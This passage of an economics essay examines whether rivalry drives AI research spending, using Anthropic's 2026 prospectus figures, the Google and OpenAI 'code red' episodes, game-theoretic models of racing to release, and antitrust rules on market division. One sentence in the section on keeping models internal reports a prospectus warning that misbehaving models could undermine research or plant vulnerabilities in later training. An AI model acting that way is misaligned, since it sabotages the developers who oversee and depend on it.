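Anthropic's actual figures are less extreme than Amodei's first example. In *AI*, a newsletter article on the prospectus, Parekh calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent 48 cents per dollar and made its first operating profit.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
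|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Computing costs | $3.3 billion | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Computing costs as a share of revenue | 70% | 48% | 58% |
| Operating profit | −$1.7 billion | $1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Most of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing in the first half went to R&D, and less than a third went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Anthropic therefore spent less than about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue on computing to serve customers, compared with 25 cents in Amodei's example. It spent at least 27 cents on R&D, not counting researchers' pay. These shares are estimates, and computing isn't the only cost of making a sale. Strauss and O'Reilly criticise Anthropic for not disclosing what it pays Amazon, Google and Microsoft,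 or what it earns through each of their marketplaces.

Anthropic raised $110.8 billion from outside financing in the first half, nearly seven times its revenue. Its research therefore depends on investors expecting large profits later, as Schumpeter's argument would suggest, but not on large profits now. The net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period has little to do with research, because about nine-tenths of it is an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into Anthropic shares.

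Anthropic was under more pressure in the third quarter. According to Mowshowitz, users disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra model. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 3.5% of the quarter's revenue.

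Yet Anthropic spent 77% more on computing than in the previous quarter. For each extra dollar of revenue, it spent an extra 80 cents on computing. It bought about half of the quarter's computing power at short notice and paid much more for it than under its long-term contracts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s compute costs rose to 58% of revenue last quarter, filing shows* (2026). Spending on staff fell slightly, but only because some share options had fully vested.

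Anthropic appears to have responded to pressure by spending more, but the total for computing combines research with serving customers, so it may have needed the extra capacity mainly to serve its growing number of customers. The operating loss is also weak evidence that Anthropic sacrificed profit to invest. It includes a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

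Anthropic's long contracts are better evidence of its plans. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's commitments had reached about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing. That is about 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, although some contracts run for up to 20 years. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic will need annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recover the money.

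These contracts would make it difficult for Anthropic to invest less even if its rivals fell behind. It would still have to pay for the computing power, although it could use more of it to serve customers and less for research. Suppliers carry some of the risk. Broadcom, for example, has agreed to absorb losses on a $63 billion chip lease if Anthropic defaults.

### What Anthropic tells investors about its rivals

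Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without self-improving AI. This is weaker evidence that rivalry drives its research than it seems, because the law requires companies selling shares to disclose what could go wrong, and a company is much more likely to be sued for leaving out a risk than for listing too many.

Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of its prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts their length at 69,800 words, more than four times as many as Meta's. A warning in such a long list shows that a risk is conceivable, but not that the company's managers think about it when they set budgets.

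Some of the warnings describe facts that others can check. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports Anthropic's concern that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which both supply it and compete with it, could keep scarce computing power for their own models and learn about its plans from its orders. Anthropic has begun leasing dedicated data centres to depend on them less, and the large sums it is spending to do so are better evidence of its concern than the warning is.

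### Google's code red in 2022 and OpenAI's in 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In December, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, redirected several groups to deal with the threat, and staff from research and other departments moved to building AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, that April.

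The annual reports of Google's parent company, Alphabet, show no matching jump in total research spending.

| Year | R&D expense | Growth in R&D expense | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $31.6 billion | 14% | $24.6 billion |
| 2022 | $39.5 billion | 25% | $31.5 billion |
| 2023 | $45.4 billion | 15% | $32.3 billion |
| 2024 | $49.3 billion | 9% | $52.5 billion |

R&D spending grew more slowly after the code red than before it. The figures cover everything from search to self-driving cars, so spending on AI could have grown much faster than the total. Capital spending, which includes data centres, hardly rose in 2023 but grew by more than 60% in 2024. Rivalry with OpenAI probably contributed to that increase, but so did demand from Google's cloud customers.

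OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. In a memo to staff described by The Wall Street Journal, Altman called for ChatGPT to become faster, more reliable and better at adapting to each user. He encouraged employees to move temporarily between teams. OpenAI put off advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

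OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within two weeks of the memo, but Simo told reporters that work on the model had begun months earlier. There is no public sign that the code red raised OpenAI's total research spending. Altman had said in November that the company had already committed about $1.4 trillion to computing over eight years. The delay to OpenAI's advertisements was short, as they appeared in February, but by March the company was making a more lasting shift towards coding.

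In both cases the company under threat reassigned staff and released products sooner. This fits Amodei's account, in which a developer chooses its computing power long in advance and can only reallocate it when a rival surprises it. The effect of rivalry on total investment would appear a year or more later, mixed with the effects of growing demand. This makes it easy to overstate how much research a code red causes and to miss a later increase.

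### A secure lead in search

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. His findings included a 2020 study from which Google had concluded that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing any search revenue. Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, because a company with strong rivals would expect to lose users.

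Google owed much of this security to distribution. It handled about 90% of American searches in 2020, and in 2021 it paid $26.3 billion to phone makers, browser companies and others, largely to be their default search engine. Few people changed the default. Shapiro's test is how many profitable sales a better product would win or protect, and a better search engine would have protected almost none for Google.

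The study doesn't show that Google let its search engine decline. Mehta also found that Google had kept innovating and had the best search engine in the industry. Even if worse results were expected to lose Google nothing, better results might still have earned it money by leading people to search more often.

Google's AI research is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a secure company stops investing, because Google's position in search looked unassailable when it did this work. In 2017 its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. In 2018 they published BERT, a language model that Google began using in search a year later. In 2020 its subsidiary DeepMind largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes.

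Google was much slower to sell its inventions. It demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but did not offer it to the general public as a chatbot. In December 2022 CNBC reported that Pichai and Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that a chatbot's mistakes would damage Google's reputation more than a startup's. The replacement effect may also have slowed Google, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could displace profitable search advertisements. AT&T had been similarly slow to sell inventions from Bell Labs.

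A secure lead may therefore do more to delay the use of research than to stop the research. But Google is only one company, so its example can't establish a rule. It was also competing in cloud computing and smartphones, where AI could help it, and its search profits gave it more money for speculative research than most companies have.

Google's lead was also less secure than the study implied. In 2020 its users' main alternatives were other search engines. By September 2025 AI chatbots had changed the market so much that Mehta cited them when refusing to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

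### How long AI leads last

No AI developer appears to have a lead as secure as Google's was in search. Patel guessed that profits would last about two months without a new model. The OECD similarly found that the developers offering the best combinations of quality and price typically kept their place for only a few months. Open-weight models have not been far behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, was close to the frontier at its release in July 2026.

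A lead of a few months is shorter than Anthropic's computing contracts, which run for one to 20 years. A leader that stopped improving its models could lose its advantage in test scores before it had paid for much of its computing power. It might keep its customers for longer, since many buyers still pay for closed models when an open-weight model with equal scores costs far less.

These comparisons cover only publicly available models, so a developer with a much better unreleased model could be further ahead than it appears. They also leave out distribution, which protected Google in search. If AI models became good enough for most purposes, Google's control of phones, office software and search might give it a more secure lead than a better model would.

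### Why a leader might keep investing anyway

A leader with no close rivals would still have a reason to invest if new models brought in enough new business. In Amodei's first example, the current model earns 3 a year after serving costs and the next one costs 10 to train. A company that looks only one year ahead and has a secure lead would give up 3 by replacing the old model, so the new one would have to earn more than 13 after serving costs. If rivals would catch up in three months and take its customers, the company would give up only 0.75, and the new model would have to earn more than 10.75.

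| What the next model would earn after serving costs | Leader with a three-month lead | Leader with a secure lead |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Doesn't invest | Doesn't invest |
| 12 | Invests | Doesn't invest |
| 30 | Invests | Invests |

If revenue rose tenfold from the last model to the next, in proportion to training cost, the next model would bring in 30 and both leaders would build it. Rivalry matters in the middle row, where the new model adds something to the market but mostly replaces the old one.

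The AI industry has so far looked more like the bottom row. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 45-fold between early 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, largely because agents could do work that earlier models could not. But the company expects growth to slow, possibly by a lot. As it does, whether the next model is worth building could depend more on rivalry.

A better model also helps the developer's own researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s risk factors include the end of humanity*, reports that Anthropic's models do a growing share of its research. The company warned in its amended prospectus that it might "imminently" reach the point at which its safety policy counts AI as dramatically speeding up progress. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that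 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%.

This gives even a developer with no rivals a reason to build better models, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will spend more. Suppose a company spends 10 a year on research and a new model makes that research 20% more productive. The company could keep spending 10 and get what would previously have cost 12. Or it could spend 8.3, make the same progress as before and save the other 1.7. A company that feared its rivals would be less likely to cut its spending.

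Earlier in 2026, Anthropic loosened its safety policy, and its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). This suggests that Anthropic might train more slowly if it were well ahead. But a company that wants to keep training has a reason to say this anyway, so the statement is modest evidence of what Anthropic would do without competitors.

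Some founders want to build the technology whether or not it pays. Altman told an audience at Stanford in 2024 that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and eventually create more value than that for society. Such remarks are easy to make, so Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, is better evidence. It set out to do research without selling any products along the way. It raised billions of dollars without competing for customers, though its investors presumably still hope for a return.

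Founders can act on these motives only if they control the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share will give its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. A separate trust will choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. These arrangements would make it hard for investors to force Anthropic to cut research and collect the profits from its existing models. They could also let Anthropic slow its research for safety reasons, at the expense of profits.

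### Investing without releasing

A developer can keep investing heavily in research while selling little of what it produces, for example because it considers a new model too dangerous to sell. Ortutay reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Using such a model only inside the company would not remove the danger. According to Nolan, Anthropic also warns that models that misbehave in internal use could undermine its research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models.

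Fewer releases would weaken competition over products, but not necessarily competition in R&D. If Anthropic and OpenAI each kept their best models for their own researchers, customers would see slower improvement even as the two companies raced to build the next model. The delay would look much like Google's delay in releasing LaMDA, but it wouldn't show that either company had become complacent.

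Keeping a model internal could also make a lead last longer. Suppose two developers sell equally good models, but one has a far better model that it uses only for research. Buyers would see close competition while that developer pulled further ahead. Competitors couldn't study the better model's answers or use it in their own research. But the developer would give up the revenue from selling the model, and it needs revenue or new investors to pay for its computing power.

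## Whether weaker competition would be a loss

If competition drives research and specialisation weakened competition, specialisation would slow AI progress. Whether that would be a loss depends on what faster progress is worth and to whom.

### What buyers would lose

The usual case for competition starts with prices. A higher price partly just moves money from buyers to developers, so not all of it is a loss to society. The clearer loss is the work people stop doing with AI because the price is too high. In the earlier example of two developers on a line, a quarter of buyers bought nothing once specialisation had isolated the developers from each other.

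Slower improvement would usually be a loss too. Developers keep only part of the benefit of their inventions, so they tend to do less research than would be best for everyone, as Intel and AMD did in Goettler and Gordon's simulations. Competing developers may also try more varied methods, as DeepSeek did, but specialists might too.

This reasoning leaves out people who neither sell nor use AI. If a model helps criminals attack a hospital's computers, faster progress can do more harm than good. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), developers who all value safety may still take more risk than they would like because they fear falling behind. But competition doesn't always have this effect, since liability and the benefits of reliable systems can counteract it.

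### Why being first can lead to early release

*AI Safety and Competition*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), analyses two developers that must each decide whether to release a new model now or later. Neither knows whether its model is safe. A developer that waits can test its model in the meantime. One that releases now finds out for certain, but if the model is unsafe it causes a catastrophe, and the developer bears part of the loss before withdrawing the model. If one developer releases first and the other follows, the first keeps more than half the market because it has more user data, can use its own model in research, and has customers who find it hard to switch.

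Suppose each model has a 50% chance of being unsafe. If a developer has the market to itself, a safe model earns it 100 in each of two periods, and an unsafe one costs it 120. Releasing now therefore loses 10 on average in the first period. Tests are perfect, so a developer that waits will release only a safe model. Two developers that release together each get half the customers and half the profit or liability. A developer that releases first keeps 75% of the customers.

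| What the developer and its rival do | Expected profit if both models have the same faults | Expected profit if their risks are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 25.00 | 37.50 |
| The developer releases now and its rival waits | 27.50 | 33.75 |
| The developer waits and its rival releases now | 12.50 | 31.25 |
| Both release now | 20.00 | 32.50 |

If the models have the same faults, each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release now and earn 20 each, although they would earn 25 each if both waited. They release early because of the first-mover advantage. If the first to release kept only half the market, it would earn 15 by going first, and both would wait.

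Correlation matters because being first helps only against a rival that also has a safe model. If the models have the same faults, a developer with a safe model always faces such a rival. If the risks are unrelated, the rival's model turns out to be unsafe half the time, and the developer then gets the whole market whether or not it went first. In that case, a developer that expects its rival to wait does better by waiting too, but one that expects its rival to release now does slightly better by also releasing now, with a payoff of 32.50 instead of 31.25. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out, and it can happen even when the risks are unrelated.

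The effect of correlation also depends on how dangerous the models are. With perfect tests, going from unrelated to identical risks multiplies the gain from being first by

1 ÷ (1 − chance that a model is unsafe).

That doubles the gain when the chance is 50% but adds only about 5% when the chance is 5%. For models that are very probably safe, the size of the first-mover advantage matters much more than correlation.

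### Why developers may wait instead

When tests are unreliable, a developer can learn more by watching what happens to its rival. Suppose the models have the same faults, tests catch three-quarters of unsafe models, an unsafe model costs its developer 150, and the first to release keeps 55% of the customers. If both wait, each earns about 8.60. If one releases now and the other waits and watches, the first earns 2.50 and the second earns 22.50. Neither wants to go first, although their combined earnings would be 25 if one did and only about 17 if both waited.

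This delay costs the developers money but may be good for everyone else, because developers pay for only part of the harm they cause. Choi and colleagues find that if the total harm is large enough, and the two periods matter about equally, society is better off when nobody releases early.

A developer without rivals can also release too early. In the earlier example, if an unsafe model cost its developer 80 instead of 120, releasing at once would earn 10 on average in the first period. A monopolist would do so even if the harm to others were ten times as large. Weaker competition removes the fear of losing customers to a faster rival. It doesn't make a developer pay for the harm to others, though higher liability could.

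### What this implies for specialisation

Choi and colleagues don't consider whether specialisation would make developers' risks less correlated. It is reasonable to infer that it would, because models trained on different work may fail in different ways. But specialists might still use the same pre-training data and methods, and so share their most serious faults.

Specialisation could have a larger effect if it gave developers different customers. In the main version of the model, both developers sell to the same buyers. If they shared no buyers, neither would lose customers by releasing second, and each would time its release as a monopolist does.

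However, specialisation could make the rush worse until those niches are settled. If Sutskever is right about accumulated learning, the first developer to master litigation will keep most of that market for years. In the example, if the first developer to release kept 95% of the customers, both would release now even if the risks were unrelated. The companies might race to claim each field and slow down only once they have divided the fields up.

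Google held back LaMDA but announced Bard soon after ChatGPT's release. This is consistent with a company waiting while its position is secure and hurrying once it is threatened. But safety may not have been Google's only reason to wait.

### Whether each extra developer makes the race worse

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, concludes that it does. The paper is a preprint without peer review, and Qi labels it "preliminary and incomplete". In Qi's model, an AI system becomes both better and safer the longer its developer works on it. The first developer to release gets a fixed share of the market, and the others divide the rest equally. Competition brings release forward to the moment when

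first developer's share × value of releasing now = follower's share × value of releasing at the best later time.

Under Qi's main assumptions, including a 70% share for the first to release, the best release time for society is 2.64, and a lone developer releases at 2.40. Two developers release at 0.38. The same formula gives 0.17 for three and 0.11 for four.

The acceleration comes from Qi's assumption that a third developer cuts the follower's share from 30% to 15% but takes nothing from the leader. If the newcomer took customers from both in proportion, the leader would have 54% and each follower 23%. The ratio of the leader's share to a follower's would be the same as before, and all three developers would release at 0.38. On OpenRouter, rivals did take share from the leaders in 2025, so the assumption looks too strong.

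More development probably does not always make a model safer either, because a more capable model can do more damage. Qi cites the four frontier models that xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released in November 2025 as a sign of the race, but developers that received new chips at about the same time might also release models close together.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) supports Qi's concern without relying on the same division of the market. It finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts those resources towards speed.

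*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) reaches a different result by studying spending on safety instead of release dates. In its economic model, a developer sells AI to businesses such as travel agencies. If the AI gives a traveller bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, so a safer AI is worth more to the agency and the developer can charge more for it.

Suppose a model is worth 40 to an agency, or 50 with extra safety training, and the agency and the developer split the gain from their deal equally. The training raises the fee from 20 to 25. If a rival then offers the agency a deal worth 30, only the gain above 30 is left to split. The fee falls to 5 without the training and 10 with it. The training still raises the fee by 5, so rivals reduce the developer's fees without changing its reward for safety.

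That reward can be too small, with or without rivals. If the training cost 7, it would be worthwhile for the agency and developer together, but the developer would gain only 5 and wouldn't do it. Tsoy also finds that total safety spending is generally lower when businesses use open-weight models, because no provider is paying for safety work that benefits all the businesses.

Tsoy's result depends on some cost of switching between developers. Without it, the developers would cut fees until none of them made a profit. The model also assumes the businesses are alike and leaves out catastrophes.

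The most important difference between these models is who is harmed when AI fails. In Tsoy's model, accidents harm customers, who will pay to avoid them. In the models of Choi and colleagues and of Qi, much of the harm falls on outsiders, who have no way to pay for safer AI. Developers in those models also gain from being first, while timing plays no part in Tsoy's.

Both results could therefore be right about different risks. Rivalry may do little harm to the reliability of a legal assistant, yet hasten the release of a model that could help someone attack a power grid. Specialisation by profession would mainly reduce rivalry over products like the legal assistant. The more dangerous abilities are likely to come from improvements in general models, and developers could still compete in R&D on those. Buyers might then lose some of the benefits of competition while the public gained little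 safety.

Governments could also slow releases without weakening competition. In Qi's model, a minimum safety standard set at the right level removes the reason to rush, because no developer can release before meeting it. A compulsory waiting period, however, can leave the public with a worse model. If developers must stop improving a model once they submit it for review, they will submit it sooner to stay ahead of rivals.

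### Specialising alone and specialising by agreement

A developer can generally choose its own speciality without breaking competition law. Anthropic stayed out of video generation, for example, but could enter if the market became attractive. If Anthropic and OpenAI instead agreed that Anthropic would stay out of video generation and OpenAI would stay out of programming, they would remove the threat of entry that might keep both companies improving their products.

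US courts generally treat such promises between competitors as illegal without requiring proof that they harmed the market. The leading example is *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1990. BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich had been selling competing courses for Georgia's bar exam. In 1980 Harcourt agreed to leave Georgia to BRG, and BRG agreed not to compete with Harcourt elsewhere. Harcourt also licensed its materials and brand to BRG for a share of the revenue. The price of BRG's course rose from $150 to more than $400.

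The court held that such agreements are unlawful whether companies split a market they already share or reserve a different market for each. Two AI developers could therefore break the law by agreeing that one will serve legal customers and the other medical customers, even if neither yet has products in both fields. Courts may examine a restriction more leniently if a genuine joint venture needs it, but Harcourt's licence to BRG did not make their agreement lawful.

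European Union law also prohibits competitors from dividing up markets, but Regulation 2023/1067 automatically exempts some agreements about who produces what. One company may stop making a product and buy it from a competitor, or two companies may each give up a different product and supply each other. They may also produce something jointly. The regulation covers services as well as goods.

Under such an agreement, one developer might stop making image models and another stop making speech models, with each buying from the other. Both developers could still sell both services, so customers would keep a choice of seller. The companies are generally not allowed to fix the prices they charge outside customers or divide those customers between them.

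The protection applies only if the companies' combined share of each relevant market is no more than 20%. An agreement above that ceiling isn't automatically illegal, but the companies must be able to justify that particular agreement. Menlo estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together received about 75% of large companies' spending on models for coding in 2025. If regulators treated coding models as a market, the two companies would be far above the ceiling.

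### Proposals to exempt AI developers

In September 2026 Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the development of AI's capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. AI companies that year asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate such a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

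Senators have proposed something narrower. A bill that Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed in July would exempt AI developers that share information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Earlier in the year, senators had also secured a narrow exemption at one stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

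There is an economic argument for letting developers agree to delay releases. In the example where both models have the same faults, each developer would earn 25 instead of 20 if it could trust the other not to release first, and the public would avoid the risk of an untested model. An agreement to divide customers has no such benefit.

Trust may be hard to establish without outside checks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses when two profit-maximising firms would slow to a safe pace without government intervention. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a game of this kind, firms can race indefinitely when risk is low but not when it is high. It also reports that hidden capabilities make a slowdown harder to sustain. Developers that keep their best models internal would have hidden capabilities.

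Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted AI companies' sincerity in asking for safety rules and antitrust exemptions together, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. A lawsuit in September alleged that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already agreed to slow development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

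Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption but saw value in official guidance. One suggested that the Justice Department could review proposed agreements promptly, and warned that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that the law lets agencies weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

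The senators' exemption for sharing threat information would not let developers divide markets. A broad exemption for slowing development would be riskier, because companies that jointly decide which capabilities to delay could also decide which company would develop each one.
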